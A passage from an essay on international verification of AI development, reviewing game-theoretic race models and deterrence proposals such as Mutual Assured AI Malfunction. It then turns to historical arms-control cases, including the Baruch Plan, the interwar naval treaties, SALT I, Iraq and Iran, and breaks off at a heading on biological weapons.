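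In a trust dilemma, both the leader and the laggard should be willing to accept inspections, since neither wants to use an advantage that might destroy its holder. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Its model weighs the winner's advantage, on a scale from 0 to 1 (where 1 means the winner takes all), against a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe from racing. The model also allows for doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, so even a confident front-runner can be unsure of victory.

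*Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds a similar problem among firms. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm would prefer to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If firms cannot monitor each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each firm holds out, hoping the others will give up first. Firms that share a wish to stop therefore also need some way to see who has stopped.

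The main practical objection is that inspectors may not be able to distinguish superintelligence from other AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are closely integrated and often technically identical (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, and that states could protect other secrets by running military AI elsewhere. They concede that this would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or train with far less computing power.

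Their argument also assumes that states mainly want to survive. A government that wants dominance for its own sake may value racing alone much more highly, and its rivals may be unable to tell.

### A decisive lead that rivals would sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a superpower would threaten to disable a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn its lead into a "strategic monopoly". The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a standoff may be the default, and describes how it could escalate from cyberattacks and the poisoning of models to the destruction of data centres. It notes that states might sabotage a project because they fear either the rival that owns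 it or the AI itself.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, it would compress a decade of AI development into a year.

A leader that expects sabotage should value a secret lead less, because it probably won't finish the project. It also has a reason to let a nervous rival inspect its harmless projects, since the rival might otherwise attack them by mistake. The laggard gains bargaining power, since it can threaten to disable a project that it isn't allowed to inspect. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect verification to develop from deterrence in roughly this way. States would begin with espionage and threats,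 and later add measures such as checks on chip locations and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that states would build such a system without strong pressure.

An inspector who learns how a data centre works also learns how to disable it. In ordinary arms control, a state tries to keep inspectors from discovering its weak points. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), however, requires each side's projects to remain vulnerable, and its proponents advise against protecting data centres in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. A government would have to accept this vulnerability in return for its rival doing the same. Leaders who think they could protect their project well enough to finish it would find this exchange least attractive.

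Iskander Rehman and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone, because a state that stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats could still steer a determined state towards less dangerous methods and force it to divert money from research to defence. David Abecassis objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months to years, and that states with good verification could agree on earlier limits. Their first answer depends on the projections being right, and a few months may still be too little for slow governments.

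Researchers also disagree about whether states would carry out the threat. Patell and Guest note that estimates of the likelihood of preventive conflict vary widely, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. If the leader thinks its rivals are bluffing, the threat no longer gives it a reason to accept verification.

### A lead that would not be decisive

Those who doubt that an AI lead would be decisive usually argue that countries gain power by using a technology widely, which takes time. *The Manhattan Trap* cites work by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on technologies with many uses, such as electricity. This work suggests that a state can remain competitive without being at the technological frontier. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly treat AI as a "normal technology" whose effects depend on slow changes in how organisations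 work. Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) argues that technological leadership is the smaller part of military power, because the winners are generally those who develop the strategy and operating concepts to exploit a new technology.

James Fearon reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons in his contribution to the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He accepts that AI could bring massive economic and conventional military advantages, but argues that no state could safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. An attacker, he says, could never test a disarming strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from outside networks.

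If an AI lead is worth less, cheating is less tempting and a leak does less damage, so the leader should find inspections easier to tolerate. But the leader also has less reason to want them. A government that sees AI as another industrial technology may agree to report accidents or share safety tests, but still consider foreign inspectors in its data centres a large intrusion for a small benefit. The laggard expects to catch up by adopting AI widely, so it may worry more about limits on its own growth than about what the leader is building.

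Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, to make military AI recognisable. They would not try to limit AI in general, because its widespread adoption would make inspections more revealing.

The strongest objection to the comparison with electricity is that AI systems, unlike electricity, may be able to improve their own technology. A small lead might then grow before other countries have time to adopt AI. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Amodei as writing that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". A sceptic can reply that faster research would not remove the obstacles Fearon describes. A superintelligent system might quickly design a disarming strike, but its owner would still have to risk the country's survival on an untested plan.

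Like Patell and Guest, Karl Mueller argues in the same volume that belief in a decisive lead matters even if it is false. A government that considers its own lead harmless may therefore want to accept some inspection to reassure a rival that disagrees.

### Warning without limits

For governments that are unsure how long a lead would last, Daley suggests an agreement that requires advance warning of large training runs but doesn't limit their size. The United States and China would have to declare any run that used more than a set amount of computing power on specified types of chip. A jointly run technical body would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and other evidence, and could request access to a site if they did not match. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what would happen after one.

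Each side would benefit by avoiding surprises. A government that knows what its rival is training does not need to spend heavily preparing for the worst. This makes the proposal attractive when both sides expect to keep developing AI and when an emergency effort to catch up would cost more than secrecy is worth.

Daley concedes that a leader confident of keeping its advantage would have no reason to join, because verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists". The proposal therefore suits governments that are unsure an AI lead would be decisive, or doubt it, and offers little to those who share Aschenbrenner's view. It could also help governments that fear sabotage, if the warnings reassured rivals, though advance notice of a training run would also help a saboteur decide when to act.

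The threshold would eventually stop being useful. As training becomes more efficient, a run small enough to be legal can produce a more capable system, and developers can also improve a system's performance by giving it more computing power after training. Inspectors must also discover an illegal run before the developer has trained and copied the model, because after that the other side can do little with the information. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, quick procedures for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties such as more inspections or reduced market access.

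### When beliefs and technology move separately

A government's view of AI and AI's actual capabilities can change independently of each other. Horowitz describes three stages in how people see a new technology. At first they expect too much of it and trust it when they should not. After some disappointments they may expect too little, even though the technology has kept improving. With experience, their expectations come to match what it can do.

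Horowitz applies this to AI in nuclear weapons systems and sets AGI aside. In the overconfident stage, a military might trust a missile-detection algorithm trained on too little data. In the stage of excessive doubt, it might ignore a good algorithm that could expose a false alarm. Union generals in the American Civil War made the second kind of mistake when they preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns to better breech-loading and repeating rifles. Not every technology goes through these stages, and Horowitz expects training and experience to shorten them.

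The same stages could affect verification, although Horowitz does not make this argument. A government that overestimates AI might refuse inspections to protect an advantage it will never have, or fear a rival's programme enough to attack it. A government that underestimates AI might see no need for inspections until it is too late to negotiate them. Experts can underestimate AI too. In a 2017 survey of AI researchers that Horowitz cites, the average respondent expected AI to need about 45 years to do mathematical research on its own, but AI systems were producing original mathematics within ten years.

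Horowitz also argues that states are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI when they are confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. If so, a government with secure nuclear forces should be less frightened by a rival's AI lead, whatever it thinks of the technology.

### Whether knowing a rival's progress calms a race

Inspections and declarations would show governments how far their rivals' AI has advanced, as well as whether those rivals are complying. Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter that this knowledge would be stabilising. She thinks the greatest danger comes from a long period in which states cannot judge each other's capabilities or intentions, as in the early Cold War, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She recommends that states be able to see information such as rivals' test results and how much computing power they use. But she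 accepts that a state counting on a temporary lead may resist revealing such information.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reaches a more worrying result. It models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.

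A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner. Its value to the losers depends on "enmity". If enmity is 0, a team is equally happy for a rival to succeed. If enmity is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, which is close to the winner-take-all belief. For two teams, the model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity | Maximum capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
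|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is safest because no team can tell whether cutting corners would benefit it. Once each team knows its own capability, weak teams take more risks to make up for their weakness, while strong teams can be careful. The winner is then dangerous only if both teams are weak.

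When everyone's capability is public, close races become dangerous even between strong teams. The leader knows exactly how much safety it can maintain before the laggard could profitably overtake it. Its safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster. When μ is large, close races are more common than races between two weak teams, so public knowledge does more harm in those rows. When μ and enmity are both lower, public knowledge can be the safer condition, as in the third row.

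These results assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If $k_i$ and $k_j$ are two states' capabilities minus their safety levels, state i wins with probability

$$\frac{\exp(mk_i)}{\exp(mk_i)+\exp(mk_j)}$$

The parameter m, the decisiveness of the race, measures how reliably a small lead produces victory, not how much power the victor gains. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows the results approach those of the earlier model. In a simulated race with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until m reaches about 6, when a performance lead of 0.25 gives a state an 82 per cent chance of winning. Luck makes cutting corners less rewarding, and safety improves fastest when capabilities are public, because the leader's chance of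 winning then depends most on m.

Public knowledge is therefore most dangerous when rivals are close, hate to lose and think a slight edge will decide the race. The winner-take-all belief is about what losing would mean, so it corresponds most closely to high enmity. Many people who hold it also expect small leads to decide the race, which would add high decisiveness. But a political leader could think that winning would bring lasting dominance and still think the outcome depends largely on luck, in which case openness might help.

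The models also give different results for large leads. In both of these models, learning that the leader is far ahead makes the race safer because the laggard has little to gain from taking risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a laggard will wait until it catches up before using a risky technology if the laggard is weak or the rivalry is only moderate. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in this line of work a larger gap increases the danger when enmity is high. Revealing a large gap might therefore calm moderate rivals and make bitter ones more reckless.

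Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their theory with two American reactions to the Soviet Union in the 1950s, though these examples do not test it. Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production without showing the missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own missiles, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviets had four. Better information might have prevented that rush. By contrast, the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik publicly in October 1957, and Washington responded by speeding up a satellite programme that it had not treated as urgent. The secret and public races overlapped, however, because the rocket that launched Sputnik was itself an intercontinental missile.

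Neither model includes an agreement. States choose their safety levels once, cannot promise each other to be careful, and cannot punish a careless rival. Information about capability can change their choices, but nobody can use inspections to enforce a safety standard. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can undermine trust and so make safety agreements harder to reach. Their result is a stronger argument against publishing how close the competitors are in capability than against verifying that each has kept its promises. An inspection system that reported only compliance would avoid much of the danger in their model, while one that published each side's test scores and computing power could increase it.

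## The American atomic monopoly and the Baruch Plan

Between 1945 and 1949 the United States held the kind of lead described in these models. It tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, dropped two on Japan that August, and had no nuclear-armed rival until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. In June 1946 the American government offered to give up the weapon if other countries accepted international control of atomic energy, including inspectors on their soil. The Soviet government replied with a plan to destroy the bombs first and settle inspection later. Neither side accepted the other's terms. Historians can compare what leaders said in public with what they wrote in private, although the American records are much fuller than the Soviet ones.

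### A plan to take dangerous work away from governments

In January 1946 the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out a policy. The committee turned to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. One of them, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. He taught the others how atomic energy worked and drafted much of their plan, which became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

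*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive) recounts that its consultants began by looking for an inspection system that would provide security, but concluded that inspection could not be the main safeguard while governments ran their own atomic industries. Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972) describes how a UN technical committee later explained the underlying difficulty, which is that most of the steps towards peaceful atomic energy are also steps towards a bomb. Inspectors would therefore find much the same equipment whether or not a country was secretly building one.

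The consultants proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant that could produce bomb material. Governments could still operate power stations, using fuel from the authority. It would be a violation for anyone else to run a dangerous plant, so inspectors would not have to work out what the plant was for. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries so that, if the system collapsed and governments seized whatever was on their territory, no country would get everything.

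A technical weakness of the plan was that it relied on "denaturing", which meant mixing another isotope into reactor fuel to make it hard to use in a bomb (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). The consultants admitted that the method was not foolproof, and it has never worked as they hoped. Without it, ordinary power stations would have needed much closer supervision.

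The consultants wrote, in the Atomic Archive text, that the American monopoly "will inevitably disappear" and that international control would only speed this up.

### Which side would have to move first

The consultants wanted to leave the sequence to negotiators, but Acheson's committee insisted on stages. According to Wu, Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime science, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its army home and now depended on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept large forces. If the United States gave up the bomb in one step, the Soviet Union would be the stronger power. Acheson wanted to use each stage to test whether other countries were cooperating before the next began. The consultants feared that a schedule would imply distrust, but they wrote one because they expected someone else would if they refused. The authority would start by surveying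 and taking control of raw materials. The United States would hand over its plants later, and the report set no date for the country to stop making bombs.

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept the international authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies. He also demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, and insisted that no great power could use its Security Council veto to escape it.

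Baruch argued for removing the veto because a long debate at the United Nations could give a violator time to build a bomb. In his speech, which appears in the Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years, but a country that seized one of the authority's plants might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. Critics such as Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto made no difference, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond without the Security Council's permission, and could even go to war.

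Zaidi and Dafoe count an early survey of Soviet resources among Baruch's changes. They describe it as a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn what the Soviet Union had and then abandon the process with little loss. However, the consultants had already put a survey of raw materials first, so Baruch inherited most of this imbalance. He added to it by requiring a working system of punishments, as well as working controls, before the United States stopped making bombs. Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, complained that Moscow had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. The plan asked Moscow to give up both before Washington decided whether to proceed.

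Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet proposal five days after Baruch's speech. The three plans differed as follows:

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous work | International authority | International authority, with more mining and refining in private hands | National governments |
| First step | Survey and control of raw materials | Survey and control of raw materials | Treaty banning the bomb |
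| When the United States gives up its bombs | Near the end, with no date | Once controls and punishments are in place | Within three months of the treaty |
| Inspection | Supplements international ownership | Supplements international ownership | Left to a committee |
| Response to cheating | Up to other governments | Swift punishment without a veto | Each country's own laws, with the veto intact |

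The Soviet order of steps was as one-sided as the American one. The United States would have destroyed its whole arsenal while Soviet scientists kept working behind closed borders. According to *Atomic Energy Control*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, Gromyko dismissed the importance of inspection as "greatly exaggerated" and argued that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

### What each side believed about the monopoly

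American officials disagreed widely about how long the monopoly would last. In September 1944 Bush and another senior science adviser, James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet test came just under five years later. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years. He relied partly on a secret programme to buy up the world's uranium, which he claimed in December 1945 controlled 97 per cent of global output. He also thought the Soviet Union's own ore was too poor to use quickly.

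Secrecy made this mistake harder to correct. Zaidi and Dafoe describe how the project's rules stopped Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard from challenging Groves effectively, while outsiders assumed that Groves had the best estimate because he knew the most secrets. Truman's belief in a long monopoly came from Groves.

Many officials also expected the bomb to win concessions in diplomacy, and some called it "the winning weapon". Byrnes took a hard line with Moscow until late 1945, when he realised that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations. He then adopted a version of Bush's plan for international control in stages. This is some evidence that political leaders become more willing to accept inspection when an advantage looks less useful. But Byrnes had bureaucratic motives too, since he wanted the State Department to keep control of atomic policy.

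The advantage was also smaller than officials believed. One American war plan of January 1946 assumed that the air force would have 196 atomic bombs. At the end of that year the country had about seven, and Truman was visibly shocked when he learned in 1947 how few there were. Many policymakers were so sure of the American lead that they even opposed a unilateral programme to detect Soviet nuclear tests.

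Stalin dismissed the bomb in public, telling the journalist Alexander Werth in September 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. But he had started a crash programme to build one in August 1945. One historian whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite estimates that it cost more than the American programme, even though the war had devastated the Soviet Union. Stalin's dismissal may have been partly sincere, since historians think he did not much fear the bomb's destructive power and expected to catch up or to compensate with larger armies. But his spending shows that he would not let the United States remain the only country with the bomb, whatever he thought of its use in war.

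### How the Soviet position on inspection changed

In the autumn of 1946 Soviet officials began to speak in favour of inspection. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, describes the change using cables from Stalin's files. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned his superiors that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, reported that the Americans were attacking Soviet proposals for leaving out control. He asked to add to them permanent international control under the Security Council, with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later.

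Holloway does not conclude that either man wanted an agreement or even thought one possible. Stalin also wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly, and a coherent alternative to the American plan helped him do that. The cables show that the Soviet leadership accepted inspection as a proposal, but not that it would have accepted inspectors.

The formal positions of the United States and the Soviet Union did move closer. Truman told Congress that the UN General Assembly had unanimously endorsed a system of control and inspection whose operations no country could veto, but he added that the problem of enforcement remained (Truman Library, 1947). The UN Atomic Energy Commission then approved a report based largely on American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council,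 where the Soviet Union had a veto.

In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed something closer to a workable inspection system. A former scientific adviser to the French delegation wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that the proposal closely resembled the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which inspectors visit plants that governments continue to own. But the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had rejected relying mainly on inspection of national industries, and most of the commission still wanted an international authority to run the dangerous plants. The talks continued without result until November 1949, three months after the Soviet test.

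### Why the Soviet Union refused

The Soviet Union wanted to catch up before an agreement could fix it in second place. If the American plan had collapsed halfway through, the United States would have kept the working plants and the experience of running them. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the Americans could keep making bombs through most of the transition. Soviet officials also did not expect an international authority to be neutral. Skobel'tsyn thought it would probably be American in reality. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb.

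Inspections under the Baruch Plan would have exposed the Soviet atomic program before they restrained the American one, so Stalin had reason to oppose them even though he was behind. He also thought he could catch up without a deal. If that was his main reason for refusing, less intrusive inspections would not have changed his mind before 1949.

Fear of espionage and attack was a separate reason for the Soviet Union to resist inspections. American war planners struggled to choose targets because they knew so little about where Soviet facilities were, and a survey of mines and plants would have given them the locations. Several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured preventive war. In 1949 George Eliot, a leading military analyst, called for the United States to threaten to attack Soviet atomic facilities with atomic bombs unless the Soviet Union accepted the Baruch Plan. Negotiators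 could in principle have reduced this fear with inspections that revealed less, or with earlier American disarmament.

Stalin also wanted to keep Soviet society closed. He opposed foreign inspection or monitoring missions on Soviet territory, and greater openness could have threatened his regime's stability. The American plan required continuing surveys for uranium and thorium, so foreigners would have needed access far beyond a few declared plants. This objection would have applied even if the weapon had been much less important.

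The Soviet Union resisted extensive inspection long after it had its own bomb, so the wish to catch up cannot have been its only motive. Its 1947 proposal, if sincere, suggests that it found visits to particular plants easier to accept than access to the whole country. Between 1945 and 1949, however, all three motives favoured refusal, and it is unclear from the available records how much weight Stalin gave to each.

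### Whether Washington expected a refusal

Baruch's attitude is the best evidence that the United States was not trying hard to reach an agreement. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, historians largely agree that he and his associates did not negotiate harder because they preferred no deal to further concessions. They thought that without a deal the United States would remain dominant in atomic weapons for decades. One historian suggests that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda. By mid-1946 the administration as a whole had lost hope in international control and was negotiating mainly so that the Soviet Union would take the blame.

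The harsh terms also had other causes. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants, and he needed a plan that Congress would accept. Bush expected the monopoly to be short, but he too wanted American concessions to come late, because he worried about the Soviet army. The one-sided order of steps could therefore come from fear of weakness as easily as from confidence in a lasting lead.

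Belief in a long monopoly probably mattered more after the Soviet Union objected, since officials who expected to stay ahead for twenty years had little to lose if the talks failed. American support for international control fell quickly in 1946 because news of Soviet atomic spies in February and disputes over Iran and Turkey had reduced American trust in the Soviet Union. Belief in a long monopoly does not explain the drop, because Groves had been predicting one since the previous November. Truman lost interest once he decided that concessions would not work against an aggressive Soviet foreign policy. By 1947 Oppenheimer, whose own report had called the end of the monopoly inevitable, was urging Baruch's successor to withdraw from the talks. He was no more confident in the American lead than before, but he had stopped believing that the United States could negotiate with Moscow.

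### Whether any plan could have worked

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They doubt that clearer or better-informed policymaking would have changed the outcome, and find it hard to imagine monitoring that would have reassured Washington without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. Agreement might have required Stalin's death in 1945, a Soviet Union willing to be a junior power, equal military forces on both sides, or leaders far more worried about an arms race.

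They are surprised that the idea got so far, and argue that radical plans for controlling a powerful technology can win official support when the technology is spectacular and people have recently lived through a disaster. Support from hard-headed officials may be essential, but it can disappear quickly, as it did with Truman and Baruch. They also warn that this is a single case and a poor match for AI in several ways. They see no obvious point at which more advanced AI would stop being worth having, whereas extra nuclear weapons add less to a country's security once it can reliably retaliate. Nuclear tests and missiles are also easier to monitor from outside than AI.

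The American offer shows that a government can propose intrusive inspections while it holds what it considers a winning weapon, at least if its rival has to open itself to inspection first. The refusals reveal less about the winner-take-all belief, because the stakes and the distrust were both extreme throughout the negotiations. The case therefore cannot show whether more trust or lower stakes would have led the two governments to agree to inspections.

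## Comparing agreements that had inspections with those that did not

The Baruch Plan talks involved both high stakes and deep distrust, but other negotiations combined the two differently. If belief in decisive stakes makes governments refuse inspection, they should have refused it most often for weapons that officials thought would transform the balance of power.

| Case | What officials thought was at stake | Who led | Could rivals monitor unaided? | Inspection demanded | Outcome |
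|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1922 to mid-1930s | Naval power, which shifted slowly | United States and Britain | Yes | None | Closed deals |
| Armies and aircraft, same period | Strength that could grow quickly in a war | Varied | No | Continuing inspections, which France wanted | No deal |
| Missile freeze, 1964 | The nuclear balance | United States | Not well enough | Extensive visits to both countries | No deal |
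| Multiple-warhead ban, 1969–70 | A return to American nuclear superiority | United States | Tests yes, production and deployment no | On-site inspection, which Washington wanted | No deal |
| SALT I, 1972 | The nuclear balance | Near parity, with the United States ahead in warheads | Yes, for launchers | None | Closed deal |
| Biological weapons, 1972–2001 | Little, in Washington's view at signing | Unclear | No | None at first, then visits under a draft protocol | Treaty without inspections |
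| Iraq, 1991–2003 | The balance of power in the region | United States | No | Access to any site | Obstruction, then war |
| Iran, 2015 | Whether Iran could build a nuclear bomb | United States | Not well enough | Access to nuclear plants | Open deal |

Governments both accepted and refused inspections when the stakes were high. Iran accepted inspectors in plants that could have produced material for a bomb, while the United States refused them for biological weapons that it had already given up. Whether rivals could see the weapon from outside and what else inspectors would have seen while checking it fit the outcomes better than the stakes did. These two factors fit the multiple-warhead ban least well, and belief in a lead seems to have mattered most in that case.

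Eight cases are too few to prove much, and they are not independent, since the United States took part in all of them. Most come from Coe and Vaynman, who chose three settings that differed in period, weapons and type of state. They note that the arms races in those settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, which makes the races important but not necessarily typical. Scholars also tend to study negotiations that left records, so the table would not include a government that was too sure of its lead to consider a deal.

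The column on stakes is the least reliable. Officials seldom wrote down how much they thought a weapon was worth, so researchers have to infer it already knowing how the talks ended. Coe and Vaynman judge the temptation to cheat relative to how well rivals could monitor, which makes it easy to conclude after a failure that the temptation was too strong. None of these governments clearly held the winner-take-all belief, either. The most ambitious officials hoped for an advantage in crises or within a region, which is much less than permanent dominance.

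### Warships, armies and aircraft between the wars

The Washington and London naval treaties, signed in 1922 and 1930, limited the size, guns and total tonnage of large warships and included no inspections. Battleships, then the main measure of naval power, took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty thought inspection unnecessary because "there can be no real doubt as to the facts", according to a 1932 memorandum that Coe and Vaynman quote. It expected spies to notice a large violation, though they might miss a slightly oversized ship. Germany and Japan still cheated on their naval commitments, as *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes, but the treaties held back competition in large warships until the mid-1930s.

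Governments also discussed limits on armies and aircraft in these years, but agreed on none. Conscription let a country expand its army quickly, and British officials observed that Germany's men of military age were all potential soldiers. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to making bombers. A spy who counted soldiers and warplanes in peacetime would therefore learn little about a country's strength a few months into a war.

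Inspections could have revealed more. The Allies had imposed them on Germany after the First World War, and French and British officials thought they had worked, but Germany had lost the war and had little choice. When the victors considered inspections of their own forces, Britain and the United States wanted to hide weaknesses rather than protect a lead. Britain resisted because its military stocks were so low, and American officials worried that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

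This comparison is unusually informative because the governments and their rivalries were largely the same. The main difference was that rivals could count battleships from outside but could not judge how quickly an army or air force would grow. Coe and Vaynman mention that countries could have got round this by banning the manufacture of all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones. Monitors would then not have had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, but every country would have lost the civilian vehicles too.

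Another explanation is that governments were trying to limit offensive weapons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* argues that the Washington treaty restricted both battleships and fortified bases to favour defence in the Pacific. The treaty also allowed the United States ten tons of battleships for every six of Japan's, but the United States agreed not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which strengthened Japan closer to home. Coe and Vaynman found few signs in conference transcripts or internal British and American discussions that governments chose which weapons to limit based on whether they were offensive or defensive. In later talks, each government claimed that the weapons it relied on most were defensive.

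### The missile freeze and SALT I

In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with extensive inspections in both countries. The Soviet Union refused. In 1972 the two governments signed SALT I, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which limited missile launchers for five years and required no inspections.

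Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to satellites. American satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines but could not count the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited the launchers instead. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, which removed one of the Soviet Union's main objections.

American officials had never been comfortable with the demand for inspections. They feared that Soviet inspectors would learn about warhead designs and the devices that helped warheads get past missile defences. A senior official later said that inspections were "really no more acceptable to the Americans than to the Russians". Coe and Vaynman write that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, because it was confident that Moscow would refuse and take the blame.

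But the balance of forces also changed. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, writes that Moscow rejected the freeze because it was behind, and a freeze would have made American superiority permanent. In 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missile launchers, while American officials expected the Soviet Union to have at most about 550 by the middle of 1968. Soviet leaders wanted to catch up before they negotiated. They had caught up by 1972, and SALT I allowed them 1,618 land-based intercontinental missiles to America's 1,054, according to a Defense Department history.

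Satellites and Soviet parity therefore arrived within the same few years, so this pair of cases cannot show which mattered more. The United States probably needed the satellites, since it would not rely on Soviet promises, and the Soviet Union may have needed parity just as much. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, but their explanation of SALT I depends on the satellites. Like Stalin in 1946, Soviet leaders in 1964 could expect to do better by waiting, regardless of what inspectors might have seen.

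Soviet leaders had other reasons to keep inspectors out. Egel and Vaynman (2021) write in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that Soviet leaders feared openness to the West would make citizens doubt the system's authority. American analysts reported in 1963 that Moscow mainly worried about revealing targets for a nuclear strike, but also objected to having an outside authority on its territory. In 1959 Moscow did accept inspections in Antarctica, where inspectors would not enter Soviet territory and little was at stake.

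### Iraq and Iran

Iraq kept obstructing inspectors after it had suspended its weapons programmes, mainly because Saddam Hussein feared that they would help his enemies overthrow him. He and American officials both expected nuclear, chemical or biological weapons to shift the balance of power radically in Iraq's favour, but that belief was not the main reason for the obstruction.

In recordings of Saddam's meetings, he and senior officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Their fear was reasonable, since Coe and Vaynman report that the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Some investigators later argued that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons, but Coe and Vaynman rely on research by Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence for that theory and a good deal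 against it.

The stakes still mattered because they led the United States to demand more inspection. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and parts of its weapons programmes came to light only after Saddam's son-in-law defected. Washington therefore wanted access to every suspicious site, including Saddam's residences. American intelligence agencies also took a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was good at concealment, so finding nothing at a few sites would have done little to reassure them. Saddam resisted most at the sites tied to his own security. Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and he may have wanted to keep that option open, but that alone would not explain this pattern.

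In its 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran accepted thorough monitoring of its reactors and centrifuge plants, but the agreement provided for none at the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors at the bases could have collected information useful for a future attack, whereas the civilian plants held few other secrets. A leader who admits inspectors to one site and refuses them at another is probably not reacting only to the value of the weapon, since that is the same at both.

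### Biological weapons

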